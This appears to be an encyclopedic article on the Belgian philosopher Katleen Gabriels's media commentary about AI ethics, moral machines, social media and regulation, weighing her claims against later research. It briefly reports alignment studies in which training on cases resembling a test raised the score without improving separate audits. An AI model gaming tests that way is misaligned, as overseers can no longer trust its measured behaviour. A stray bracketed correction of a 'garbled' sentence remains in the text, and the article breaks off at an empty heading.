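# Katleen Gabriels's public commentary on AI in Flemish and Dutch media

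## Who Gabriels is and why Gabriels speaks in public

Katleen Gabriels (born in 1983) is a Belgian moral philosopher and philosopher of technology at Maastricht University. Since 2016, Gabriels has written and spoken about digital technology, and increasingly about artificial intelligence, for general audiences in the Netherlands and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. This work includes two popular books, a column, many newspaper interviews, public lectures and regular appearances on radio and television.

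Gabriels studied languages and ethics before turning to computers. The *Katleen Gabriels* page on researchportal.be, the Flemish research register, lists a master's degree in Germanic philology from KU Leuven (2005), another in moral sciences from Ghent University (2009) and a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, or VUB (2014). Gabriels originally planned to become a journalist. In Observant's *My trap is that I find too many things interesting* (2021), an interview with Maastricht's university paper, Gabriels recalls writing a master's thesis on Second Life, a virtual world where people moved around as avatars and could be whoever they wanted, and wondering who people become in such a place and what determines its norms. A doctoral post on that subject then opened in Brussels, and Gabriels took it instead of going into journalism. The dissertation combined moral philosophy with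 an empirical study of moral life among Second Life's users.

Gabriels did three years of postdoctoral work in Brussels, taught at Eindhoven University of Technology from April 2017 to December 2018, and moved to Maastricht in 2019, according to Maastricht University's profile page *Katleen Gabriels*. Gabriels ran the bachelor's programme in Digital Society there from 2020 to 2024 and became associate professor in 2024. Gabriels told Observant that one reason for choosing Maastricht was that Dutch degree programmes paid more attention to the ethics of technology than Flemish ones. Gabriels currently researches the moral basis of the AI Act, the European Union's AI law, and the monitoring of children and ageing parents.

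Gabriels works in computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions computing raises, including those of AI. Gabriels focuses on how moral values influence the way people make technology and how technology in turn changes moral values and habits.

Phones at concerts make a good everyday example, and the details are in Gabriels's first popular book, *Onlife* (2016). Smartphones got audiences into the habit of watching a band through a screen. Some people came to think of this as a small failing. In early 2016 Club 45, a nightclub in Hasselt, spread a picture of a crossed-out camera with the slogan "Live in the moment". Then the disapproval became a product. Yondr sells a pouch that holds a concertgoer's phone during the show, and artists such as Alicia Keys ask their audiences to use it. So a device changed a habit, the habit provoked a norm, and the norm produced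 another device. (Gabriels adds a less lofty motive: the pouch also stops new songs from leaking online.)

### *Onlife* and the claim that logging out is an illusion

The book's title comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who coined "onlife" for the complete interweaving of online and offline experience. Gabriels's main claim is that people in countries like Belgium can no longer log out. Parents post ultrasound pictures on Facebook before their baby is born, and some Flemish graves carry QR codes that link to the dead person's social media profiles. The book also describes people handling email at work, friends switching between conversation and WhatsApp, and phones that interrupt their owners every eighteen minutes on average.

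Gabriels tells this partly as a history. In the early 1990s going online was a distinct act that tied up the telephone line and annoyed the rest of the household. Later that decade users began to produce content as well as look it up. Mobile internet then made the difference between logged in and logged out more or less meaningless. Next came the Internet of Things, which added sensors and a connection to ordinary objects such as scales and toothbrushes. Gabriels describes a morning in 2020 when the alarm clock uses its owner's diary and the traffic reports and the toilet screens for disease, and remarks that most of the equipment was already on sale. Being on sale is weak evidence that a device is widely used, though, since fitness trackers became common but smart toilets have remained a curiosity.

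The moral argument concerns what happens to the data. A company can reuse the same records indefinitely, for purposes nobody has thought of yet, and Gabriels asks how anyone can give informed consent to a use that does not yet exist. Connected devices also let companies look into the home, which is then no longer private in the old sense. Gabriels wants to correct an imbalance in which citizens and consumers become transparent while the firms and governments that hold the data often stay opaque. *Onlife* acknowledges the technology's benefits and rejects any return to an idyllic past that never existed. Its last chapter is a plea for speaking up and for disobedience.

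In an interview for Maastricht University's *Algorithm and Blues* in late 2020, Gabriels said it was "actually quite easy" to leave a filter bubble, the narrow range of views that a personalised feed shows its user, by going offline, talking to people and reading a serious newspaper with different politics. This seems to conflict with the 2016 slogan that logging out is an illusion. The two are consistent if the slogan is about records and the later advice is about attention. A person can put the phone in a drawer for an evening, but shops, employers and relatives will still have the data they have already stored. Read that way, the claim holds up well, but it is narrower than the chapter title suggests.

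*Onlife* quickly found an audience. Radio 2, a channel of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, invited Gabriels to discuss it on 6 October 2016, according to VUB's *Invited by Radio 2 (VRT) to talk about my book Onlife* (2016). The website Doorbraak published an interview in January 2017, and the book won the 2016 Book of the Year award of Liberales, a Flemish liberal think tank. The book also led newspapers to consult Gabriels again. In January 2018, *De nieuwe mens* (2018), a series on technology and human life in the daily De Morgen, presented Gabriels as one of its four regular experts and as the author of *Onlife*.

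Gabriels was already talking about AI in public well before *Regels voor robots* ("Rules for robots"), the 2019 book on the subject. VUB's *Radio interview on the ethical problems of AI* (2017) dates one broadcast to 8 March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The entry doesn't include the station's name or what Gabriels said.

### Where the commentary appears

Flemish newspapers ask Gabriels to comment on a wide range of stories. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Newspaper contribution (interview)* (2018) lists an interview with De Morgen on 16 April 2018 about the Dutch singer Dotan, whose image had been polished by fake social media accounts. VRT has interviewed Gabriels on broader topics. Maastricht University's *Interview on the Belgian Radio 1 (VRT)* (2019) lists an interview on 16 January 2019 for the Radio 1 programme *De wereld van Sofie*, about the possibilities and pitfalls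 of the internet.

The Dutch national business daily Het Financieele Dagblad interviewed Gabriels on 2 February 2019 for a piece on fifteen years of Facebook, listed in the register as Maastricht University's *Eén groot sociaal experiment* (2019). Regional media give Gabriels more space. The magazine Chapeau published an eight-page interview with Gabriels in September 2021, according to the page numbers in Maastricht University's *Interview in Chapeau magazine* (2021).

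Gabriels also wrote a column for the technology news site Innovation Origins. The site's author page, *Katleen Gabriels*, lists eighteen titles without dates, though the title "2020 as a philosophical experiment" suggests that piece dates from around 2020. Other pieces concern smart toilets, Alan Turing, the disappearance of rituals and the position of women in universities. Gabriels's public lectures included a talk on AI and big data at the Dutch Science Gala on 26 November 2020.

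Much of the newspaper work is behind paywalls, and the university registers usually list little more than a title and a date. Editors write most headlines, so a title is poor evidence of what Gabriels thinks. The books, columns and freely available interviews are the easiest places to find the arguments, though many more people may know Gabriels from newspapers or television. Attribution also needs care, because one of the Maastricht research-group lists, Maastricht University's *Press/Media*, mixes the work of many colleagues and includes an item on English in higher education by a different Gabriels, Reinier.

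### The case for academics in public debate

Gabriels's reasons for speaking in public have hardly changed since the foreword to *Onlife*. The foreword opens with the philosopher James Moor, whose 1985 article *What is Computer Ethics?* warned that computer operations are invisible. A program can copy its user's data, or let somebody watch, without the user noticing. Moor expected this to enable covert control, computer crime and invasions of privacy. Gabriels calls those worries prophetic and complains that they reached the public far too slowly. Gabriels thinks such knowledge must not stay in journals and at conferences, because the debate has to be public.

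In Maastricht University's 2020 interview, Gabriels made the same argument with more historical background. Academics had been warning about privacy and cybercrime since the 1970s and 1980s, she said, but the subject "only reached the mainstream some years ago". Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents on mass surveillance by American intelligence brought it there, followed by the scandal around Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

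Gabriels's history is a little too simple. The Dutch census of 1971 met widespread public protest over privacy, so academics were not the only ones worried. Whistleblowers and journalists were behind the two breakthroughs Gabriels names. Those cases show that academic publication failed to alert the public, but not that academics on talk shows would have done better. A more modest version of the argument seems right to me: when a leak comes, someone who already understands the subject has to be available to explain it.

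[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "A more modest version of the argument holds up better: when a leak comes, somebody who already understands the subject has to be available to explain it."]

In May 2017 The Guardian published Facebook's internal rules for moderating posts. Gabriels commented on them in De Morgen within days, as Eindhoven University of Technology's *Newspaper contribution (interview)* (2017) records.

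A second reason for the media work and popular books, Gabriels told Observant, is to offer "resistance to the rhetoric of technology companies" and of politicians who are badly informed or uncritical. Few politicians have a background in science or technology, Gabriels said in the 2020 interview. It is good that they take advice, but this can expose them to people who use AI hype (claims that exceed the evidence) to sell products, and they may then underestimate the need for regulation. Academic conferences don't solve this problem because journalists and politicians don't attend them.

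Gabriels most wants to correct the misconception that computers are objective. The example in Observant is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. An algorithm helped decide who counted as a risk, and Gabriels points out that it was more likely to flag people with dual nationality. Developers can build their values into a design without intending to, and people who believe machines are neutral will not think to look for those values.

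An obvious objection to media work is that it rewards academics for commenting beyond their expertise. Maxie Eckert, a science journalist at the Flemish daily De Standaard, makes this case in general terms in *De professor zal het wel weten, toch?* ("The professor will know, right?", 2025). Eckert writes that newspapers presented a stem-cell researcher and a health economist as coronavirus experts during the pandemic. According to Eckert, journalists check scientists less critically than business leaders and can inadvertently print an opinion as established fact. Eckert wants reporters to compare an expert's claims with the collective knowledge of the field.

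Eckert's examples are mostly medical and do not include Gabriels, and the test applies only partly to an ethicist. A reporter can look up the research consensus on hormone therapy, but there is no such consensus on what Facebook owes its users, and a reader can weigh a moral argument without trusting the person who makes it. Ethicists also make factual claims, however. In the 2020 interview, Gabriels discussed Facebook's ban on the QAnon conspiracy movement, which had accidentally removed a Belgian satirical magazine, and concluded that technology was unlikely to fix such failures to understand context. This was a prediction about engineering, and language models have since become far better at interpreting context.

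Gabriels does not seem to have answered the objection directly, but came closest in the same interview by saying that a proper discussion requires "an awareness of how the technology works and how ethics works". Philosophers can fall short of this demanding standard as easily as politicians. Gabriels's comments on virtual worlds, connected devices and the monitoring of children draw on research, but those on a pop singer's fake accounts are less closely connected to it. In Observant, Gabriels partly concedes this breadth, admitting that finding too many things interesting could be a trap, though the remark was about research topics, not interviews.

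Gabriels said in 2020 that outreach took up most of Gabriels's free time and that academia should reform to acknowledge it. At Maastricht, Gabriels joined a working group on rewarding staff who share their knowledge of large social problems as well as those who publish. Gabriels received some recognition in September 2021 with the Edmond Hustinx Prize, worth €15,000. It is a research prize, but the jury stressed the work's "important social impact".

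It is harder to decide how a university should measure such work. In *Gender- en carrièrepatronen bij sociale wetenschappers in de geschreven pers*, Jonker, Theunissen and colleagues (2022) searched Flemish newspapers and magazines for the names of 6,948 social scientists at Flemish universities. Only 11.2% appeared at all in 2019, while the three most visible professors had 290, 227 and 216 mentions. Men made up 68% of those who appeared. The sample does not cover philosophy, so it cannot show Gabriels's share of attention, but the study is relevant to the reform Gabriels wants. Jonker and colleagues suspect that press coverage leads to more coverage, because reporters under time pressure call people they already know, and they warn that a simple count of mentions would put younger researchers at a disadvantage. They recommend adding measures of quality, which would also partly address Eckert's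 complaint, since a count gives the same credit to a careful interview and a careless one.

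## Moral machines and AI hype, 2019 to 2021

Gabriels's second popular book, *Regels voor robots*, grew out of an academic year in VUB's Willy Calewaert chair, which involved lecturing on philosophy to future engineers and producing some kind of publication. In Innovation Origins' *It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI* (2019), Gabriels tells interviewer Lucette Mascini that a book for everyone seemed the best choice, partly because the chair guaranteed an English translation. The translation, *Conscientious AI*, came out in 2020. The Society for Women in Philosophy shortlisted the Dutch original for its Hypatia Prize.

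The book launched on 25 November 2019 at Bozar, an arts centre in Brussels. Maastricht University's *Regels voor robots* (2019) lists Alexander De Croo, who became Belgium's prime minister a year later, among the panellists. The next day Gabriels discussed the book on *De Afspraak*, a talk show on Belgian national television, according to Maastricht University's press list. Gabriels gives the argument in most detail in the two-part Innovation Origins interview and in her columns for the same site.

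### Why Gabriels rejects the infallible moral machine

Mascini pointed out that the book "Rules for robots" contains no list of rules. Gabriels replied that no such checklist exists, and in the book she calls it naive to rely on science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots. Moral rules depend on context. Even the ban on killing has exceptions, for self-defence or, as Gabriels told Maastricht University, for people in uniform.

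People also disagree about what makes an act right, and a programmer would have to choose one view. In Innovation Origins' column *Tomorrow is good* (2020), Gabriels considers two options. One is the golden rule, which tells people not to treat others in ways they would not want to be treated. To apply it, a computer would need to work out what it would want in many hypothetical situations, predict how its actions affect other people, and account for those people wanting different things. The other is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness overall. Here the programmer has to assign a number to the effect of each act on each person. Those effects have further effects, so the calculation never ends unless the programmer sets a cut-off, which might leave out terrible suffering that comes just after it.

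These are good reasons to think no machine can apply either theory completely, but humans don't either. People who follow the golden rule make a rough guess and act on it, and the column doesn't show that a machine couldn't guess as well as they do.

A later column, Innovation Origins' *Can we teach Artificial Intelligence to make moral judgements?* (2021), deals with machines that learn from examples. Gabriels starts with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people mostly judge by intuition and look for arguments afterwards. An algorithm could perhaps acquire something like intuition by playing through millions of moral scenarios, much as the program AlphaGo learned the board game Go. Gabriels worries that the algorithm may pick up a pattern that merely reflects what is popular. She adds that a convincing judgement also needs reasons that other people can check for prejudice.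 Since philosophers don't agree on which reasons are best, the developers' definition of morality, and the data they choose to go with it, will determine the machine's judgements.

The comparison with Go shows the difficulty more clearly than Gabriels does. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can use the result of every game to assess how well it played. Nothing comparable determines the right answer in a moral scenario, so somebody has to decide it.

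Gabriels told Maastricht University about teaching data scientists and designers who believe they can turn ethics into a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Gabriels considers this extremely difficult and quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that nobody can build anything quite straight from wood as crooked as humanity. The version in Innovation Origins more bluntly calls the idea that morally fallible people could make an infallible system "a utopia".

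That last inference is weak. Fallible people have built calculators that don't make arithmetic mistakes and chess programs that beat every human player. The lack of an agreed standard is a much better argument, because without one it isn't clear what "infallible" would mean. Infallibility is also a fairly easy target, since few engineers promise moral perfection. The practical question is usually whether a machine would do better than the person it replaces.

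### The self-driving car

Mascini asked Gabriels about a case from the book. A self-driving car carrying its owner and his wife meets a bus. Either the car drives into a ravine, killing the couple, or the bus goes in, killing its twenty passengers. A car instructed to save as many people as possible would therefore drive into the ravine and kill the couple.

Gabriels thought such dilemmas make the debate about self-driving cars too narrow. The car could try to stop, and hardly any driver has ever had to choose between hitting a young pedestrian and an elderly cyclist. When Mascini insisted on a case with no way out, Gabriels said countries should agree on an international rule. Mascini then supposed that the bus was carrying drug traffickers to their execution, and later that the car's driver had just invented a cancer drug. Gabriels had little patience with these variations but accepted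 the point behind them, that nobody can program perfect judgement. Gabriels gave the more ordinary example of someone who believes in saving the greatest number but will choose differently if the one person who has to die is their partner.

A defender of moral machines could use the same example to argue that a car might decide more fairly than a driver who would sacrifice five strangers out of love, because the car has no partner to favour. Gabriels herself endorses an impartial rule in Germany's code for automated driving, under which a car may not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age. The Moral Machine, an online experiment at the American university MIT, had asked visitors to make such choices in thirteen crash scenarios.

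Gabriels got two details of the German code wrong, though neither affects the argument. Gabriels said it was not a checklist of twenty rules, but the government's ethics commission set out twenty numbered rules in 2017. Gabriels also said the Germans had adopted one of the Moral Machine's results, that human life takes precedence over animal life. The two agree on this point, but the MIT team published its results in October 2018, more than a year after the code. The commission also wrote that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, which is close to Gabriels's view.

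I don't think it's inconsistent to say that morality depends on context and also support a ban that applies in every context.

The two are compatible if the ban only limits what a programmer may consider and leaves the rest of the decision open. The call for one international rule is harder to defend, since Gabriels's whole argument starts from moral disagreement. Gabriels also expects self-driving cars to prevent many accidents that tired, careless or drunk drivers now cause, so a car does not have to be morally perfect to be worth having.

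### Breast scans and a virtual Socrates

Gabriels went further on medicine, telling Maastricht University in 2020 that algorithms were already helping doctors diagnose breast cancer in some Belgian hospitals and would one day be so accurate "that it would be immoral not to use" them. Later evidence from the Swedish MASAI trial points the same way. In the trial, which Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, about 80,000 women had their breast scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. The AI-supported group had about a fifth more cancers detected, and the radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Doctors still made the final decision, so the trial supports a duty to give them the software, but not a duty to let it decide.

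In Innovation Origins' *Moral advice straight from the computer* (2020), Gabriels asks whether AI could also give moral advice. People often decide badly because they are stressed, short of time or unable to process all the information. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu call humans "suboptimal information processors", a phrase that also appears in the Flemish AI Academy's *Invitation* to a lecture by Gabriels. An AI adviser might be more consistent and impartial if its training data were good enough. Gabriels imagines a "virtual Socrates" that asks pertinent questions, points out mistakes in a person's thinking and then gives advice. But she notes that computers would need to be much better at language, and that ethics is a grey area where the whole task is weighing things up.

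A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but no such test exists for moral advice. This is probably the best reason to welcome AI for reading scans but hesitate to use it for moral advice.

Gabriels did not reject the adviser altogether. *AI Moral Enhancement*, a later academic paper she wrote with Volkman, proposes several AI "mentors", each trained in a different tradition of wisdom. A user would hear several points of view and still have to do the thinking. The designers would no longer have to choose a single theory, although they would still decide which traditions to include.

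Language models have since made it possible for people to try the virtual Socrates. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This removes the language obstacle and outdates the 2020 description of moral machines as mere thought experiments. The study measured what readers liked, not whether the advice was right, and Gabriels had warned in 2021 that a machine might learn what is popular instead of what is good.

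Evidence is mixed on whether AI gives more consistent moral advice than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with ordinary Americans. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more than people did, and most of them tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. This is good evidence for Gabriels's claim that makers' choices determine the moral output, even when the makers don't intend it.

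Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has tried to teach morality more deliberately, with a "constitution" that explains how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

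So developers can, at least to some extent, teach a model moral behaviour that carries over to new situations, and Gabriels's 2021 verdict that the question was "highly speculative" no longer holds. If anything, the case against the decision tree looks stronger, because training models to give reasoned advice carried over better than training them on the test cases. But nobody is close to building an infallible system. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

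The constitution also does not answer Gabriels's point about choosing a theory, because Anthropic chose the text. In *Algorithms are neither neutral nor value-free*, an interview from around 2017, Feldman asked Gabriels about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting offensive messages on Twitter. Gabriels said that AI needed a moral code and that the whole of society should debate it, not only companies and experts. A constitution that a company writes for its own product does not meet that standard.

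### AI hype and superhuman machines

In 2020 Gabriels joined a round table on Europe's digital competitiveness at the AI Summit held by the political news organisation POLITICO. She told Maastricht University that some politicians understood the subject well, and named Philippe De Backer, Belgium's minister for the digital agenda until a change of government around that time. Her worry about AI hype and regulation concerned other politicians, though the interview gives no example of one misled by a seller. The European Commission proposed the AI Act months later, in April 2021, so her worry may apply more to national parliaments than to the EU.

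Gabriels countered the hype by separating what AI can do from what it can't do yet and what it may never do. In *Rules for robots*, a Maastricht University article from about 2020, she called AI "absolutely amazing" at computational tasks such as chess, but said that it had hardly any autonomy and struggled with language. She also called much of the emotion recognition software on the market "basically untrustworthy bullshit". Her judgements on autonomy and language were fair in 2020 but are now out of date, because language models converse fluently and AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Her criticism of emotion recognition has held up better. The AI Act bans most uses of the technology in workplaces and schools, partly because of doubts about the science.

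Gabriels also wanted companies to publish how accurate their products are. The AI Act partly requires this, since makers of high-risk systems must state accuracy in the instructions for use.

Gabriels said very little about machines that might surpass people in general. The closest comment is in Innovation Origins' *Tomorrow is good* column of 1 December 2019, about the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks believes that people are machines with emotions and that engineers will eventually build a conscious computer, but declined to predict when. Gabriels called this caution wise, because the brain is extraordinarily complex and scientists know too little about it to copy it. In the 2020 column on morality in machines, Gabriels wrote that robots could in principle become people's "moral mentors" if they ever proved less fallible.

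The publisher's summary of *Regels voor robots*, reproduced on the Dutch library site Bibliotheek.nl, is more dismissive. It says self-aware robots with free will are a long way off, if they ever come, accuses the media of spreading fear, and turns to ethical problems that already exist. Those priorities were reasonable for 2019, but the summary ties the danger to consciousness. AI has since become far more capable without anyone copying a brain, and an agent doesn't need to be self-aware to do damage. The joke in the university's article on the book about a "robot apocalypse" at least a decade away is by the article's writer, Florian Raith, not Gabriels.

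### Ethics by design

If no machine can be morally perfect, a lot depends on the people who make it. Gabriels argues for ethics by design, which means raising moral questions before and during design, not once a product is on sale. The August 2019 *Tomorrow is good* column in Innovation Origins uses car safety as an example. Engineers modelled crash test dummies on an average man, 1.77 metres tall and weighing 76 kilograms, although women have less muscle in the neck and upper body and are more prone to whiplash. Critics said earlier female dummies were little more than smaller versions of the male ones, and Europe only got a dummy based on an average woman in 2014.

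Mascini challenged this line of thought in the second part of the interview, Innovation Origins' *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019). A soap dispenser in a public toilet had failed to detect dark-skinned hands, and Mascini asked whether that was a moral failure or just stupidity. Gabriels agreed that nobody had done it on purpose but considered this a weak excuse, since everyone uses public toilets and the designers had treated their own bodies as the norm. She said users also have some responsibility, but much less power than designers.

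Gabriels therefore wants compulsory ethics courses for engineers, like those Gabriels taught at Eindhoven, and a version of the Hippocratic oath in which designers promise to do no harm. Gabriels told Maastricht University that ethicists can teach people how to reflect together, but that people should not come to them "for the truth".

A course might well have prevented the soap dispenser problem, though so might a better test procedure. A course is less likely to help where the harm is intentional. In the same article, Gabriels describes teams at social media companies that work out how to make their products as distracting as possible. Their employers pay them to do this. An oath would give these designers a reason to refuse, but without regulation the company could find somebody else.

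Gabriels cites the Dutch coronavirus app as a good example of ethics by design. Citizens and ethicists took part from the beginning, Gabriels told Maastricht University, and the process brought the conflict between privacy and public health into the open. No calculation could have settled that conflict neutrally. The health ministry launched the app, CoronaMelder, nationwide in October 2020. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and the app warned users who had been near someone who later tested positive, without recording anyone's location. A temporary law made it illegal to force people to use the app.

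CoronaMelder is an odd model for AI, because it did not learn from data and its makers could say exactly what it would do. But it also depended on software they did not control. In April 2021 the ministry stopped the warnings for two days because a flaw in Google's Android software let other apps on a phone read the codes. The ministry switched CoronaMelder off in April 2022.

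## Social media, deepfakes and surveillance, from 2019

Gabriels calls the work of some teams at social media companies "distraction by design". The examples in Maastricht University's article on *Regels voor robots* are notifications, endless scrolling and autoplay, which starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. These features make money for the companies, and Gabriels's criticism of social media is mostly about where that money comes from.

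### Why outrage pays

In 2020, Gabriels explained Facebook's business model to Maastricht University. People give the company personal data in exchange for using the platform, and it uses the data to target advertisements at them. Advertisers want people to look, so Facebook has to hold its users' attention, and clickbait does this well: "the more incendiary and outrageous, the better". She says people have always fallen for such material, but platforms have made it much easier to spread and to target. False stories also travel faster than people can check them.

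Later evidence mostly supports this. The whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked a large set of internal Facebook documents in 2021, and Gabriels discussed them with the data protection lawyer Paolo Balboni in Maastricht University's *Terms and conditions of our future*. According to the article's introduction, the company appears to have known it was helping to spread false information and content that made people angry. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the mechanism on Twitter and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed users more posts expressing anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

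But advertising can't be the whole explanation. Netflix made autoplay familiar while earning its money from subscriptions. Any company that gains from longer use has a reason to distract people, so Facebook might well keep the endless scroll even if it charged a monthly fee.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, features that Gabriels had listed about six years earlier.

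### Zuckerberg's words and deeds

In late March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opinion piece asking governments to regulate the internet more actively. It covered harmful content, elections, privacy and people's ability to move their data between services. Zuckerberg wanted election laws to cover divisive political issues as well as candidates, according to AFP's *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019).

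Some politicians were unimpressed. Katarina Barley, then Germany's justice minister, replied that Facebook could give its users the highest level of data protection without waiting for a law, according to AFP's *Germany doubtful about Facebook chief's reform pledge* (2019). Philippe De Backer, the Belgian minister whose understanding of technology Gabriels later praised, told Radio 1 that the responsibility lay mainly with the company. He also complained that Facebook had built a business on collecting and spreading data with far too few checks, the trade site Computable reported.

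Gabriels commented in an interview and on *De Afspraak* on 1 April 2019, according to Maastricht University's press list. The interview's headline was about Zuckerberg's words and deeds contradicting each other. She made that argument at length in *Why Zuckerberg and Jobs kept their children away from their own creations*, a column published by Innovation Origins on 27 June 2021. In 2010 Zuckerberg had called privacy a "dynamic social norm" and claimed that people were increasingly comfortable sharing information. In 2013 he bought the four houses next to his own to give his family more privacy.

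The charge of inconsistency has aged well. The EU adopted much of what Zuckerberg had requested, and in January 2025 he complained that European laws were institutionalising censorship. In the same announcement he ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. (Facebook's parent company has been called Meta since 2021.)

The column is less convincing about children. Gabriels mentions the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which developers admit they are strict about their own children's use of technology, and Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, who told a New York Times journalist that his children did not use the iPad. Despite its title, the column gives no evidence about Zuckerberg's children. The fact-checking site Snopes traced the story about them to an open letter of August 2017, in which Zuckerberg hoped that his newborn daughter would play outside and read Dr. Seuss.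 Most parents share that wish, which doesn't amount to a ban on screens.

Jobs did say that he limited technology at home, and *Peter Thiel and other tech billionaires are publicly shielding their children* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes other billionaires who do the same. But these habits are weak evidence that a product harms children. The parents may know something that the public doesn't, or they may share the worries of other well-educated parents. The examples do expose a double standard, as Gabriels intends, but the column proposes no remedy.

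### Leaving the filter bubble

Gabriels said in 2020 that leaving a filter bubble was "quite easy" and that so few people did it because "we're often too lazy". This is odd, because a few sentences earlier Gabriels had described an industry that makes money by holding people's attention. If a company employs specialists to keep someone scrolling, laziness is at best half of the explanation. Gabriels also said there was no quick fix, and put more hope in education.

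Gabriels got one supporting figure wrong when she said that almost half of US citizens used Facebook primarily as a news medium in 2016. The Pew Research Center had found that 44% of American adults got news there, including people who saw only an occasional article.

Recent research suggests that the bubble may be a smaller problem than hostility. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they had built to resemble YouTube. Recommendations that pushed people towards more one-sided videos had little effect on their political views, at least in the short term. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how often about 1,250 American users of X (formerly Twitter) saw posts expressing contempt for political opponents. After ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer towards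 the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale. A person in a perfect bubble would never meet an opponent, but much of the material that holds attention on social media is about how awful opponents are. This fits Gabriels's account of outrage better than it fits the advice about bubbles.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested something close to Gabriels's remedy. They randomly assigned American users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched it off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following even after switching it off. It also gave less prominence to the traditional news media that Gabriels recommends.

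Personalised feeds were also hard to keep switched off. The Digital Services Act gives users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that does not rely on profiling, but Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised one. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice. Gabriels's advice is still good for anyone who follows it, but as an answer to the business model it depends on millions of people individually resisting something that a court could partly change with a single order.

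### Disinformation at public expense

On 11 June 2021 De Morgen published a double interview with Gabriels and the philosopher Tinneke Beeckman about the documentary *Future Shocked*. Maastricht University (2021) lists the interview's headline, which translates as "We pay for our own disinformation", but does not say which philosopher it quotes. Gabriels made a similar argument that August in Innovation Origins' *Social media forces politicians into incessant selfie campaigns* (2021).

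Belgian parties receive public money and spend some of it on Facebook. At the end of 2018 the Flemish nationalist party N-VA paid for a campaign there against the UN migration pact. De Morgen checked the six slogans and found five false, so taxpayers had funded false claims directed at them. Gabriels connects this to a wider change in politics. Politicians used to campaign mainly around elections, but social media has led them to campaign all year, with selfies and expensive publicity that brings brief attention and solves nothing.

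As a remedy, Gabriels advises politicians in the column to focus on the long term if they want to be remembered for a long time. This won't help much, because politicians have to win the next election first, and Gabriels had just explained why quick points are so tempting. Regulation has had more effect, partly by accident. In October 2025, as EU rules on political advertising took effect, Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU because it considered the rules unworkable. Parties can no longer buy a campaign like the one of 2018 on Facebook, but they can still post false slogans for free.

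### What Facebook takes down

Gabriels has also worried about companies removing too much content. In 2020 Facebook took down a satirical magazine by mistake and apologized after the magazine complained. In August of that year De Morgen interviewed Gabriels about Facebook's ban on Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, the blackface helper of Saint Nicholas (Maastricht University, *Door Zwarte Piet te weren, erkent Facebook dat normen veranderen*, 2020). With the ban, an American company settled for its own platform a question that the Dutch and the Flemish had argued about for years.

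*The influence of Facebook on freedom of information*, a column published by Innovation Origins on 28 November 2021, is the fullest treatment. It draws on the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which looks at what people can actually do, not just what they are formally allowed to do. For example, a nearby park is of little use to someone who finds it too dangerous to enter. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that contribute to a good life, including bodily health, play and control over one's political environment. Gabriels proposes checking how any new technology protects or threatens each one.

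The test gives two results for Facebook. Advertisers don't want their products next to abusive posts, so commercial interests limit what people may say. Users also cannot know what Facebook has withheld from them, because it doesn't disclose what it removes.

The first point is in tension with Gabriels's claim that outrage is profitable. Both can be true if the company wants people angry enough to stay and posts mild enough for advertisers, but then advertisers sometimes limit the harm that Gabriels blames on advertising. The second point was right about individual decisions but somewhat overstated, since Facebook already published its rules and regular totals of removed posts. The Digital Services Act now obliges platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post, to hear complaints and to send their decisions to a public database. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found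 Meta's appeals process inadequate because users could not properly explain themselves or add evidence, as a satirical magazine would need to do.

Gabriels was mistaken about American law when she said in the 2020 interview that Facebook could now be held legally responsible in the United States and therefore had a financial reason to fight fake news. Section 230 of a 1996 law protected platforms from liability for most of what their users posted, and it still did after 2020.

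### Deepfakes

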